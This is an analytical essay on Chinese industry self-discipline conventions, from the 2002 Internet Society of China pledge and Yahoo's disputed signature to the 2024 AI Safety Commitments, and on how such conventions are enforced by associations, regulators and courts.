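# Chinese industry self-discipline conventions and the 2024 AI Safety Commitments

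## What a self-discipline convention is and who stands behind it

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), six promises about how they would manage the risks of their AI systems. Seven months earlier, sixteen developers, only one of them Chinese, had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul. Are these 2024 Commitments a local version of the Seoul Commitments, or the latest in a line of pledges that Chinese companies have signed since 2002 with their regulators involved?

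There is evidence for both readings, some in the wording of the Chinese text and some in the institutions behind it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared the Chinese and Seoul texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). The language was so similar, and in places identical, that he took the Seoul text to be the direct inspiration. He also noted that the alliance behind the Chinese text works under a ministry's guidance and had produced its own self-discipline pledge about five years earlier.

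### The vocabulary

A self-discipline convention (自律公约) is a written set of duties that companies in one industry sign. An association or institute close to a regulator usually drafts it, a first group of companies signs, and others can join later. The word 公约 is also used for international treaties and for the house rules of a residential block, where the parties likewise sign one common text.

A commitment (承诺) is a promise that a company makes in its own name, alone or alongside others. China's large internet platforms used this word for the letters they published in 2021, and the 2024 document uses it too. An initiative (倡议) is less demanding. Its issuers propose a line of conduct and appeal to others to follow it, and a company can support the appeal without taking on a definite duty. Here, "pledge" covers conventions, commitments and initiatives. A pledge is "state-guided" if a body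 that answers to a government department convened, drafted or supervised it, even though only companies signed.

The labels "convention" and "commitments" overlap in practice. The signatories of the 2024 Commitments declare that they act through industry self-discipline (自律) and accept the text as their code of conduct, which is nearly the definition of a convention. A document's title is therefore weak evidence of which tradition it belongs to.

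The word 自律 joins "self" to a character that means rule or restraint, and translators render it both as "self-discipline" and as "self-regulation". In English, self-regulation suggests an industry that writes and polices its own rules, often in the hope of keeping the state out, while self-discipline suggests companies that hold themselves to a standard, whoever set it. Chinese organisations do not observe this distinction when they write in English. The Internet Society of China's English description of itself lists "industry self-discipline" among its tasks and a few pages later reports on its work in "industry self-regulation". The English text of the 2024 Commitments uses both words in one paragraph. So does the expanded version of July 2025, CnAISDA's bilingual *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) (the 2025 Framework), where the Chinese has 自律 each time. "Self-discipline" is the safer default for the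 Chinese practice, because the standard tends to come from or through a regulator.

The word 自律 (self-discipline) can also describe pledges by Western companies. When six American technology executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI at the White House in September 2026, the website of China National Radio called it an AI safety 自律 agreement in the headline *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (央广网, 2026).

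The Chinese word 安全 also has two English translations. It can mean safety (a system does not cause harm) or security (nobody breaks into it or steals from it). *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) discusses this ambiguity in the 安全 self-assessment that Chinese rules require of algorithm developers, which could be translated as a security assessment or a safety assessment. The 2024 Commitments cover safety with pre-release model testing, and security with data encryption and penetration tests of infrastructure. The English translation of the 2025 Framework uses both words, "security and safety". The double meaning matters for the comparison with Seoul because an English reader will associate the title "AI Safety Commitments" with the Western debate on AI safety, while the Chinese title shares its key word with a decade of rules on network security and data security.

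### The regulators, the institute and the associations

Three regulators appear repeatedly in the history of these pledges. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry and telecommunications, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) handles competition and consumer protection. Both answer to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, algorithms and generative AI. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, which gives it access to the Party leadership that an ordinary ministry lacks. None of the three reports to another, but they issue rules together where their fields overlap. For example, all three issued the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms with the Ministry of Public Security. Sheehan judged in 2023 that CAC was the clear leader in AI governance,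 though he thought its position might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under MIIT. It advises on policy and also tests and certifies technology. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, observed that people often take CAICT's views for the ministry's, but that MIIT's leadership had not yet issued its own policy document on "trustworthy AI", CAICT's main theme. A CAICT text therefore carries less authority than a ministerial order.

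The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which released the 2024 Commitments, dates from 2017. Its members are companies and research bodies, but Sheehan calls it a "government-sponsored industry body". Its staffing supports that description, since CAICT serves as its secretariat and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general. The 2024 Commitments are therefore closely linked to the government through CAICT, which is MIIT's institute, rather than through CAC, which leads on the binding rules for AI. Sheehan describes Chinese ministries as notoriously competitive, each pushing its own projects in the hope that the central leadership will adopt them. The Commitments could be one of these projects as much as a settled government position.

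AIIA and CAICT also work together on certificates for AI systems. CAICT issued the first batch, for facial recognition, in November 2021. A company deciding whether to sign an AIIA pledge may well depend on the same people for its test results, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them that has little to do with the pledge's content.

The Internet Society of China (ISC), the association behind the 2002 internet pledge, is older and larger. It was inaugurated on 25 May 2001 and says it has more than 1,200 members, from internet companies to universities. ISC describes itself as non-governmental, but some of its leaders are former ministry officials. In the same presentation, it introduces its president at the time, Shang Bing, as a former vice minister of MIIT and former chairman of China Mobile, a state-owned operator. ISC still had a former ministry official among its leaders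 in July 2026, when Zhao Zhiguo, a vice-president of the society and formerly MIIT's chief engineer, spoke at its annual conference (王 and 张, 2026).

Companies can help draft these conventions. According to *華為、阿里等簽自律公約* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, CAICT drafted the newest one, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user with some independence), together with Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin and others. The China Federation of Internet Societies, an umbrella body for internet associations, was among the organisers. How much the companies changed the draft is not public, but a convention described as "state-guided" may still be one that companies worked on before signing.

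### How an association registers, and what decoupling changed

Chinese law treats an industry association as a "social organisation", a non-profit body that members form voluntarily. The State Council's *Regulations on the Registration and Management of Social Organizations* (社会团体登记管理条例, 1998) set the basic rules. Under the 2016 version of the Chinese text, a supervisory unit (业务主管单位), normally the government department for the association's field, must examine the application and consent to it before the civil affairs department registers the association. Every association must comply with national policy as well as the law, so one that sponsored a pledge against that policy would put its standing at risk.

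Officials call this arrangement dual management. Traditionally, the supervisory unit remained responsible long after the founding for the association's political education and party work, finances, personnel, seminars, foreign contacts and donations from abroad. The unit also made the first review in the annual inspection. Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026) summarises a March 2026 revision that dealt mainly with mergers, terminations and the debts of associations that close.

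The government itself came to regret some effects of its close ties with industry associations. In *習近平政権下の「市場化」政策形成の磁場* (2021), the political scientist Kojima Kazuko describes how critics blamed these ties, and the monopoly over permits that some associations gained from them, for holding back the market economy. She looks for the roots of the problem in the 1990s, when market reform put administrative bodies under heavy pressure to shrink.

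In July 2015 the Party and the State Council published a plan to "decouple" (脱钩) associations from government. It applied to nearly 70,000 of them, according to China Development Brief's *Plan to "decouple" industry associations and chambers of commerce*. Wang Yong, then a State Councillor, wrote in *扎实推进行业协会商会与行政机关脱钩改革* (2016) that the plan would separate institutions, functions, assets and finance, personnel, and the handling of party-building and foreign affairs. He also called strengthening party work the top priority of the reform. So a decoupled association was to leave the ministry's payroll and premises but remain under the Party.

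Three rounds of decoupling pilots covered 422 national associations, according to China Daily's *"脱钩"改革 (tuōgōu gǎigé)* (2019), and in June 2019 ten departments issued guidance for extending the reform. An official list of 795 national associations, *全国性行业协会商会脱钩改革名单*, shows the same 422 as already decoupled and 373 as still to follow. Of the 39 that MIIT supervised or had once supervised, 30 had decoupled and nine, including ISC, had not. The list is undated, so ISC may have separated since. AIIA is not on the list, so this round did not cover the alliance that later released the 2024 Commitments.

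Separation from government also left associations under official supervision. The latest step is 中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅's *关于推动行业协会商会深化改革的意见* (2026), issued by the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, dated November 2025 and published the following April. Associations that still have a supervisory unit are to separate from it gradually, but each decoupled association gets an "industry management department" that guides and oversees it and shares responsibility for its party work. The Party's social work departments coordinate the system and vet candidates for the leadership of associations, with political criteria first. Associations must report major matters, and the authorities are to monitor their foreign exchanges and ideological work more closely. Caixin's *China's Industry Groups Must Serve the Market* (2026) took the document as an attempt to sever "lingering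 ties" with government, more than ten years after the first plan. The document redistributes supervision at least as much as it cuts those ties. Several offices replace the single ministry that once controlled an association's money and staff, and the Party's offices have gained influence among them.

### The legal footing

Chinese law encourages industry associations to draft conventions. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law both direct industry organisations to strengthen self-discipline, and lower-ranking regulations repeat this for their own fields. For example, under Article 7 of the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*), in force since 1 January 2025, the state supports industry organisations that draw up norms of conduct for network data security in line with their charters, strengthen industry self-discipline, and guide their members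 to protect data better.

The article is addressed to associations. It does not require companies to sign anything, and the articles that set fines in the same regulations do not list it. Article 19, by contrast, requires providers of generative AI to manage the security of their training data, and a provider that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of up to one million yuan. Breaking a convention's promise to protect training data carries no such penalty, although Article 19 may already require the same conduct from the company that signs.

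The 2026 opinions require more than Article 7, though they are a policy document and not a statute. They direct associations to set up systems of self-discipline and to circulate notices about members who break the rules, suspend them or expel them. An association can use these penalties only against its own members, and a pledge that companies sign at a conference may have no membership association behind it.

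### The main pledges, 2002 to 2026

The drafter of a convention is not always on record. 新浪网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) reports that the July 2026 convention had 31 first signatories and was released at a forum at ISC's annual conference, but it does not name a drafter. 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) lists twenty joint initiators for the November 2026 convention, with CAICT first.

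| Date | Drafter | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | ISC | Internet industry |
| 2012 | ISC | Search engine services |
| 2019–2020 | AIIA working groups under CAICT officials | AI industry |
| 2021 | Platform companies, each in its own name | Lawful operation of online platforms |
| December 2024 | AIIA | AI safety and security (2024 Commitments) |
| July 2025 | CAICT, for the research network CnAISDA | AI safety and security (2025 Framework) |
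| July 2026 | Not on record | Personal information and AI agents |
| November 2026 | CAICT with companies | Development of AI agents |

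## The 2002 internet pledge: drafting, duties and signatories

The Public Pledge on Self-Discipline for the Chinese Internet Industry (中国互联网行业自律公约) of 2002 was the first in the series and is among the best documented. The full text survives in Chinese and English, Tencent announced that it had signed, and Yahoo had to defend its signature in public.

### Drafting and launch

ISC was less than a year old when it produced the pledge. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002), ISC "wrote and is distributing" it. *The Great Firewall of China*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece from that August, also names ISC as the drafter. It is unclear how much companies or officials contributed.

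The government's influence is easier to trace in the wording. Article 1 rests the pledge on a four-part guideline: develop the internet vigorously, strengthen its administration, take the benefits while avoiding the harms, and make it serve China's purposes. Jiang Zemin, then general secretary of the Communist Party, had taken a similar line in July 2001, when he told a Central Committee lecture on law that China should develop information networks quickly but also manage them more firmly. *The Internet Timeline of China 1986~2003* (2012), by the Chinese domain name registry CNNIC, records both the speech and a November 2001 convention in which the Communist Youth League and several ministries set out a code of online conduct for young people. ISC used the same format for its pledge for companies four months later.

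Under Article 24, a signatory that thinks ISC has applied the pledge unfairly may complain to ISC's supervisory unit, which the text calls only the 主管部门, the department in charge. Human Rights Watch's *Yahoo! Risks Abusing Rights in China* (2002) identified that unit as the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor.

An ISC spokeswoman told the Associated Press (*China Internet Portals Sign Pact*) that the pledge was launched on 16 March 2002, while CNNIC says ISC issued it in Beijing on 26 March. The later date is more likely because Article 26 requires ISC to publish the pledge within 30 days of its taking effect, which happens when the initiators sign. DigiChina's *China Internet Sector Self-Discipline Convention* (2002), a translation hosted by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives the publication date as 24 April. That is 29 days after 26 March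 but 39 days after 16 March. This is not conclusive, since ISC could have missed the deadline, but a one-digit error would easily explain the earlier date.

ISC's English version carries the note "Revised July 19, 2002". The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body, preserved that version in *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002), beside a Chinese version headed "final text". The Chinese text matches DigiChina's copy except for a few characters and punctuation marks, so ISC probably revised only the English. Under Article 27, a change to the Chinese text would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the signatories, and there is no sign of such a vote.

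The English and Chinese versions differ in ways that matter for classifying the document. Article 9 of the English version has a fifth item, a promise to remove unlawful information, that the Chinese lacks. Most of the English duties use the words "we pledge", where the Chinese has bare verbs such as "observe" or "oppose". The English version therefore reads like a commitment in the companies' own voice, while the Chinese reads like a set of rules.

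### How the signatures came in

On paper, joining was an individual act. Each organisation applied for itself and could leave by notifying ISC.

Tencent's signing was more collective. According to Tencent (2002), its representatives and those of 20 other internet companies signed on 29 June 2002 at a meeting organised by the Guangdong Communications Administration and the Guangdong Internet Society. They signed on behalf of 61 companies in the province, so 40 companies apparently joined without sending anyone. The Communications Administration was the ministry's provincial arm and licensed internet services there, so Tencent's own regulator helped run the event. Tencent's notice described promoting the pledge "under the leadership" of the two organisers.

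Communications administrations in other provinces may not all have done the same, but batches of this size would help explain how fast the list grew. By mid-July ISC counted more than 300 signatories, and Guangdong's 61 companies made up as much as a fifth of them if ISC included them all. By November more than 1,200 organisations had signed, according to China Daily's *The stage of industry formation*.

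A Yahoo spokesman gave a much lower figure that autumn, "close to 140 media outlets". The Associated Press reported 140 as the size of ISC's membership, so he may have confused the two numbers. If the membership figure is right, signatories outnumbered members by more than two to one in July. Most signatories were therefore not ISC members, and Human Rights Watch was wrong to write that hundreds of ISC's members had signed.

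The signatories included the portals Sina and Sohu, Peking and Tsinghua universities, online media, technology companies and government offices. The government offices are an odd inclusion in an industry self-discipline pledge, because a public body has to follow state regulations whether or not it signs. Their presence suggests that the organisers wanted a show of broad support as well as promises from the firms whose conduct was at issue. China Daily's history of the period lists the pledge among the government's measures to administer the internet that year, alongside new rules on online publishing and internet cafés.

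### What the signatories promised

Articles 6 to 18 set out the duties of conduct. The other articles cover principles and procedure, including ISC's power to expel a signatory. Most of the duties fall into three kinds. Some of the procedural articles are best grouped with the duties because they govern how rival companies treat each other.

| Kind of duty | Articles | Main content |
|---|---|---|
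| Restates existing law | 6 (in part), 9(1), 9(3), 12, 13 | Obey internet regulations, keep out and remove harmful information, respect intellectual property, oppose hacking and malicious code |
| Goes beyond existing law | 6 (in part), 8, 9(2), 9(4), 10, 11 | Follow state policies, keep users' data confidential, avoid links to harmful sites, refuse such sites access, guide users' behaviour |
| Between competitors | 7, 15, 21, 22 | Compete fairly, cooperate, settle disputes by talking, report violations by other signatories |

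Articles 14, 16, 17 and 18 are harder to classify. They cover policy proposals, domestically developed technology, international cooperation and openness to public criticism, and contain few commitments that anyone could check.

Article 9(1) is the clause that drew foreign attention. Signatories promise to refrain from "producing, posting or disseminating" information that "may jeopardize state security and disrupt social stability", breaks the law, or spreads superstition and obscenity. They also promise to monitor what users post, "according to law", and to remove harmful material promptly.

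Much of what signatories promised was already compulsory. The State Council's measures on internet information services, issued in September 2000, banned nine categories of content, including threats to state security and social stability, superstition and obscenity. A provider that found such content on its site had to stop transmitting it, keep a record and report it. The pledge puts more emphasis on looking for this content, but the banned subjects are largely the same. The promise to respect intellectual property also followed recent law, since the legislature had added online distribution to the Copyright Law in October 2001.

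The pledge never defines "harmful information". Officials used the phrase broadly, and CECC's *China's Largest Internet Portals Enter Into Another "Self-Discipline" Arrangement* (2004) gives examples from Party and police websites. In one, a police official in Sichuan told colleagues to seal up harmful information with "severe political problems". A company trying to honour the pledge would therefore have had to guess what officials might object to. The categories in the 2000 measures were already vague, so the problem largely predated the pledge.

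Other duties went further than the law. Article 9(2) bars signatories from linking to websites that contain harmful information. The 2000 measures had no such general duty, although an official might have argued that a link spreads the content behind it. Article 10 requires internet access providers to inspect domestic and foreign websites and block access to those that publish harmful information. The Associated Press described existing policy as holding service providers responsible for sites they hosted. A duty to inspect foreign sites appears to go beyond that, and it would have made companies duplicate the state's own blocking.

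Article 6 commits signatories to obey state policies as well as laws and regulations. These policies can change without legislation. The article also commits signatories to the "moral code of socialist spiritual civilization", a Party phrase for public morals. A regulator could cite this code, though no court could have applied it as a rule.

Article 8 committed signatories to keeping users' information confidential and using it only for purposes they had promised to users. China had no general law on personal data in 2002, so the article offered users something that legislation did not, though critics rarely mentioned it.

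The duties between competitors have little to do with censorship. Article 7 opposes unfair competition, which China had prohibited by statute since 1993, so it could also count as a restatement of law. The procedure for handling disputes was newer. Companies in dispute should negotiate in a spirit of mutual understanding, or ask ISC to mediate, for the sake of the industry's unity. Any signatory could also report another to ISC and ask for an investigation. For portals that were only starting to make money in 2002, a forum for complaints about rivals may have been more useful than the rest of the pledge. Handling these complaints also gave ISC a purpose that did not depend on censorship.

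### The dispute over Yahoo's signature

Yahoo ran its Chinese site from Beijing and Shanghai in a joint venture with Founder, a Chinese software firm. Its Beijing office confirmed in July 2002 that Yahoo had signed the pledge. A company spokesman later said it had signed in May, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report relayed by Lehman, Lee & Xu's *China Information Technology Law Newsletter* (2002). May is the better date because it comes from Yahoo. CECC's *Yahoo Co-Founder Discusses Chinese Government Internet Censorship* (2005) gives March, which may be the month the pledge was launched.

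On 30 July Kenneth Roth, the executive director of Human Rights Watch, wrote to Yahoo's chief executive, Terry Semel (Human Rights Watch, 2002). Roth accepted that Yahoo had to obey the law wherever it did business, but objected that no law required a company to sign the pledge, so Yahoo had endorsed censorship voluntarily by signing. He also argued that because the pledge left "harmful information" undefined, Yahoo would have to suppress virtually anything that the authorities disliked. The pledge would thereby make private firms enforce state limits on speech. In a press release ten days later he said that if Yahoo implemented the pledge, it would turn "from being an information gateway to an information gatekeeper". He wanted the company to withdraw and, in the meantime, to tell Chinese users what it monitored, excluded and reported.

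Yahoo's answer hardly changed in four years. In August 2002 the company said the pledge only ensured that internet companies would follow existing Chinese regulations, according to the Benton Foundation's *Communications-Related Headlines for August 14, 2002* (2002). The spokesman who gave the May date said the same. Michael Samway, a Yahoo lawyer, repeated it in a letter of 1 August 2006 that appears in Human Rights Watch (2006). He wrote that all the major internet companies in China had taken part and that the pledge was "a reiteration of what was already the case".

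With or without the pledge, Yahoo had to keep banned content off its site and remove what it found. The measures on internet information services already required this when Yahoo signed, which supports its answer on the main point. The online publishing rules that press-freedom groups attacked that summer do not help Yahoo's case, because they took effect on 1 August 2002, after it had signed. China Law & Practice's *Administration of Internet Publishing Tentative Provisions* (2002) shows, however, that those rules were based partly on the earlier measures.

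Human Rights Watch also overstated the pledge by saying in its press release that signatories agree to report offending websites to the authorities. The pledge contains no such promise, but the law did require Yahoo to report offending content. The 2000 measures included a reporting duty, and the new publishing rules required publishers to notify the press administration immediately.

Article 9(2) of the pledge, on links, covered something that the general measures did not expressly require. It applied to Yahoo, and guiding users to other websites was a large part of Yahoo's business. Article 10, with its duty to vet foreign sites, applied to access providers and so probably not to a portal such as Yahoo. The newsletter reported that Yahoo's Chinese site offered no working links to information about banned religious groups such as Falun Gong. It is unknown whether the pledge caused this,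 since Yahoo could have removed the links earlier or for other reasons.

Yahoo also accepted ISC's supervision, which no law imposed on it. If the pledge really added nothing, the company had no legal reason to sign. Meg Davis of Human Rights Watch said in August 2002 that there seemed to be no clear reason for Yahoo's signature. Four years later the organisation asked Yahoo whether it had signed voluntarily or under pressure from the authorities. Samway did not answer the question in his letter.

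There is some anecdotal evidence of pressure. In *Internet firms urged to sign self-discipline pact*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Vest (2004) wrote that the Ministry of Information Industry had been "encouraging" foreign operators to sign for at least three years. He claimed that every foreign operator with an open internet service in China had signed by June 2004. His dates are imprecise, because the pledge did not exist in June 2001, but his account is consistent with what happened in Guangdong, where the regulator helped to organise the signing.

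The dispute is therefore partly about what signing the pledge changed. Yahoo was mostly right that its legal duties stayed the same, and Human Rights Watch was right that a company can obey a law without publicly endorsing it. The later case of Shi Tao, whom the Chinese authorities accused of a political crime, supports both points. Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the authorities information about him, and Samway wrote that they had demanded it and that the company was legally required to comply. Refusing to sign in 2002 would not have removed that obligation, but Yahoo would not have publicly endorsed the system that imposed it.

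### The news pledge of December 2003

Regulators were already working on stricter content rules when ISC launched its pledge. DigiChina's *Provisional Internet Publishing Management Regulations* (2002) records that the press administration approved the publishing rules in December 2001 and the Ministry of Information Industry approved them in June 2002. The pledge appeared between those two approvals, when the rules had already been drafted, so it did not lead to their drafting. Its more lasting contribution was a format that ISC could reuse.

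Article 29 allowed signatories to draw up further agreements for individual branches of the industry. ISC's committee on internet news produced one for news services, dated 8 December 2003, which Sina, Sohu, NetEase and dozens of news outlets signed. The method had political support. In a message to a national internet conference on 6 and 7 December, Vice Premier Huang Ju had praised ISC for implementing self-discipline conventions and called for more self-discipline.

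The Chinese text in CECC's *Pledge of Self-Discipline for Internet News Information Services* (2003) has only ten points, and several come almost word for word from the 2002 pledge. The first point repeats the four principles of patriotism, obedience to law, fairness and good faith (爱国、守法、公平、诚信) and the appeal to the interests of the state and the whole industry. The 2003 text also repeats the ban on harmful information, adding pornography. The promise to guide users towards civilised internet use is identical in both documents. Common political phrases could explain some of the overlap, but not the whole sentences that recur unchanged.

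The changes brought the text closer to news regulation. Signatories had to hold the legal qualifications for news services, and their reports had to come from lawful sources and be objective, truthful and "correct in orientation" (导向正确). Orientation is the Party's usual term for whether coverage leads opinion the right way, so an accurate report could still break this promise.

In 2002 the signatories accepted "supervision and criticism" from all parts of society. The sixth point of the 2003 text dropped the word "criticism" and had them accept the government's administration and the public's supervision (自觉接受政府的管理和公众的监督). Companies were already subject to government administration, so the promise created no new power. But it made submission to the regulator an explicit part of self-discipline, which the 2002 pledge had expressed only as obedience to laws, regulations and policies.

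The news pledge also omits many of the 2002 pledge's procedures, including its articles on amendment, withdrawal and mediation between companies. Signatories instead agree that ISC's news committee will supervise and inspect compliance, and they promise to follow any future norms based on the pledge's principles.

On 15 September 2004 Sina, Sohu and NetEase announced a self-discipline alliance for wireless internet services, again promising to resist harmful information. According to CECC, all three had signed both earlier pledges, so this was their third such promise in thirty months.

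## How conventions are enforced by associations, regulators and courts

A company that breaks a self-discipline convention may have to answer to the association that runs it, to a regulator or to a court. Only the association's powers come from the convention. A regulator can impose a penalty only under a law or regulation, and a court can award damages only under a statute, although the convention may serve as evidence.

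### What an association can do to a signatory

Under the 2002 pledge, ISC can investigate a signatory on its own initiative or after another signatory complains, and it tells all the signatories what it found. Article 23 allows a penalty only if ISC has verified the breach and the breach had harmful effects. In the Chinese text, ISC either circulates a notice among the signatories or removes the company from the pledge, depending on the circumstances. In the English version that CECC preserved, ISC announces its findings and may also expel the company. Neither version provides for a fine, compensation or a warning to the public.

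Expulsion is a mild penalty when any signatory is free to leave. An expelled company loses some standing with its peers, but it keeps its licence, its customers and any ISC membership. ISC has to publish which companies join and leave, but it does not have to explain why a company left, and notices of a breach go only to the other signatories. A lack of press reports would therefore not prove that ISC has never issued a notice or expelled a company.

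Later conventions let more people complain and gave the supervisor somewhat stronger tools. In July 2007 companies that register internet addresses for customers signed CNNIC's *Self-Discipline Convention of Internet Address Registration Service Industry* (2012). Its eight promises mostly protect those customers. For example, the companies promise not to trick or coerce anyone into registering an address and not to pester people by telephone, fax and mail. Anyone can report a breach using the telephone number or e-mail address given in the text. CNNIC sets a deadline for correcting the breach and exposes companies that miss it. CNNIC was also the national domain name registry, so the companies probably had reasons unrelated to the convention to care about its opinion.

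ISC's convention for search engines dates from 1 November 2012, and the full text is in DigiChina's *Self-Discipline Convention for Internet Search Engine Services* (2012). Any organisation or individual may report a signatory whose breach has caused harm. ISC's self-discipline committee checks the complaint or arranges a test, and can then issue an internal warning, censure the company in national media, or deal with the matter "in other ways". The convention has no clause on expulsion. Public censure could hurt a search engine more than a warning circulated to its competitors, because it could drive away users and advertisers.

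| | 2002 internet pledge | 2007 address registration convention | 2012 search-engine convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | ISC | CNNIC | ISC's self-discipline committee |
| Who may report a breach | Signatories | Anyone | Anyone |
| Penalties | Notice to signatories, or removal from the pledge | Deadline to correct, then exposure | Internal warning, censure in national media, or other measures |
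| Disputes between signatories | Negotiation, or mediation by ISC | No procedure | Negotiation, mediation if both sides agree, then a proposal to regulators |
| Companies that have not signed | Invited to join | CNNIC may notify them or refer them to the authorities | Urged to comply |

Article 20 of the search-engine convention also sets out a procedure for questions that the text leaves open. ISC brings the search companies together to discuss the contested point. Any agreement they reach becomes an annex that all signatories must follow. Otherwise they vote, and ISC treats the result as an important basis for its proposals to regulators. This is an awkward way to settle a dispute between competitors, because established companies could easily outvote a new entrant that they would like to see fail.

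### Why the penalty usually comes from a rule

Many duties in these conventions restate existing law, so one act can break both. If a portal that had signed the 2002 pledge left banned political content on its site, the Internet Society of China could have removed it from the pledge. The authorities could also have acted under the State Council's measures of 2000, whether or not the portal had signed.

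Similarly, the search-engine convention requires signatories to delete links to infringing content after a rights holder sends a legally valid notice, so a company that ignores the notice may well be breaking the law too. When a regulator punishes a signatory for such conduct, there is little reason to attribute the penalty to the convention. The 2021 antitrust fines on large platforms were also based on statute.

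A convention can bring a dispute to a regulator's attention. If mediation under the search-engine convention fails, Article 16 allows a proposal to the "relevant management departments" on how to handle the case. The 2007 convention lets CNNIC refer even companies that never joined to the authorities. Neither text obliges the authorities to act on a referral, but the officials who receive one may already know the background. According to TechZone360 (2012), MIIT officials attended the ceremony where 12 search operators, including Baidu, Qihoo 360 and Tencent's Soso, signed the search-engine convention.

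Regulators have also intervened directly in disputes. In 2010 Tencent, which runs the QQ messaging service, and Qihoo 360, which makes free security software, fought publicly over a Qihoo program that altered QQ on users' computers. 邢 (2013) writes that MIIT's intervention calmed the dispute, known as the "3Q war", although the companies went on to sue each other.

If a convention goes beyond existing law, a regulator may have no legal basis for a penalty. Signatories to the search-engine convention agree to respect robots.txt, a file that website owners use to specify which pages automated programs may collect. Programs can ignore the file. Article 7 describes respecting it as a matter of international industry practice and commercial norms, and cites no law. In 2012, a search engine that ignored the file risked censure by ISC and perhaps a lawsuit, but a regulator would have needed some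 other rule to fine it.

Lawmakers later covered part of this ground in the 2017 revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which added an article on internet businesses that deals with obstructing or disrupting another company's lawful online products and services. According to a review of internet competition cases by the law firm Guantao, these disputes mostly involve browsers, security software, video players and similar tools. Regulators also have interim provisions on online unfair competition, which are included with the law in a collection of competition rules on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's website. A company that interferes with a rival's software today may therefore break a specific legal prohibition, whether or not it has signed a convention.

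### How a convention can matter in court

Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires businesses to act fairly and in good faith and to observe the law and business ethics (商业道德). A company can sue a rival under this article for conduct that none of the law's specific prohibitions covers. The Supreme People's Court narrowed the vague standard of "business ethics" in a 2009 case over export quotas for kelp. According to He Wei and colleagues (2022), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, the court held that judges should apply the ethical standards of market participants in the particular trade. A judge therefore has to find out what companies in that trade regard as fair, and a convention that such companies have signed is an obvious source of evidence.

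*Tencent v. Qihoo*, the lawsuit that followed the 3Q war, was the best-known test of Article 2 on the internet. It was important enough that a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court presided over the five-judge panel, according to China Trade News (2013). According to WIPO's summary of the judgment, *Qihoo and QGOA v. Tencent Technology and Tencent Computer*, Qihoo had built a program called KouKou Bodyguard specifically for use with QQ. The program examined QQ and told users that QQ had a serious health problem, with 31 faults in 40 items tested. If users clicked to repair the faults, the program replaced QQ's security screen with its own and promoted Qihoo's main product, 360 Safeguard.

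Tencent sued Qihoo in June 2011. The Guangdong High Court ordered Qihoo to apologise publicly and pay five million yuan for unfair competition and for damaging Tencent's reputation with false claims. The Supreme People's Court upheld the decision in February 2014. It reasoned that offering a free service and earning money from advertising and paid extras was a common and lawful business model, which Qihoo also used. It held that Qihoo had interfered with Tencent's business to win customers for itself, and that technological innovation did not excuse this. According to WIPO's summary, the court based its decision on good faith and fair competition. The summary does not mention a convention. The judges may also have considered industry conventions, since a summary leaves out much of the evidence, but the reported reasoning does not depend on them.

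Courts have also written their own rules for online competition. In a different dispute between Baidu and Qihoo, the Beijing High Court ruled in 2013 that a company may interfere with another's service only if the public interest requires it, and then only by necessary and reasonable means. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, calls this a doctrine of non-interference. In 2016, a Beijing court issued guidelines that drew on earlier judgments. One rule targets companies that use another website's content without permission and draw away its visitors (Hogan Lovells, 2016). Iqiyi, a video platform, had won this kind of protection against software that copied its videos and blocked its advertisements. Judges could therefore develop standards for the internet industry case by case, without waiting for an association to draft them.

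In March 2022 the Supreme People's Court gave conventions an explicit place in this kind of reasoning. Its new interpretation of the law replaced one from 2007. At a press conference the court's judges named inconsistent rulings on new types of unfair competition as one of their main concerns, according to Schwegman's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues Judicial Interpretation of Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2022). Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's interpretation (2022) defines business ethics as the norms of conduct that a particular field of business generally follows and recognises. To decide whether a company has violated them, a court weighs several factors:

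- industry rules and commercial custom
- the company's state of mind
- the choices open to the other parties to its transactions
- the effects on consumers, market competition and the public interest

Article 3 adds that courts "may refer to" (可以参考) codes of practice, technical norms and self-discipline conventions issued by the department in charge of the industry, an association or a self-discipline organisation. A judge may therefore use a convention as evidence but does not have to, and can disregard a clause that companies sign and then ignore. Because the list covers texts by both regulators and associations, a court does not need to decide whether a state-guided convention is really the industry's own work.

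Under Article 1, conduct that falls outside the law's specific prohibitions counts as unfair competition only if it disrupts market competition and harms the lawful interests of another business or of consumers. A company that breaks a promise without causing such harm is therefore not liable under Article 2.

### Whether companies that have not signed are bound

The conventions differ on whom they bind. The search-engine convention says that it applies to ISC members and to companies that joined the 2002 pledge, and only proposes that others follow it. On its face, a company that signed the pledge in 2002 was subject to a text that appeared ten years later. The pledge provided for such branch agreements, so its signatories may have found this less surprising than it sounds. However, the convention is inconsistent, because its rules on complaints and penalties refer to companies that signed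 the search-engine text. This suggests that ISC had no clear power to censure the rest.

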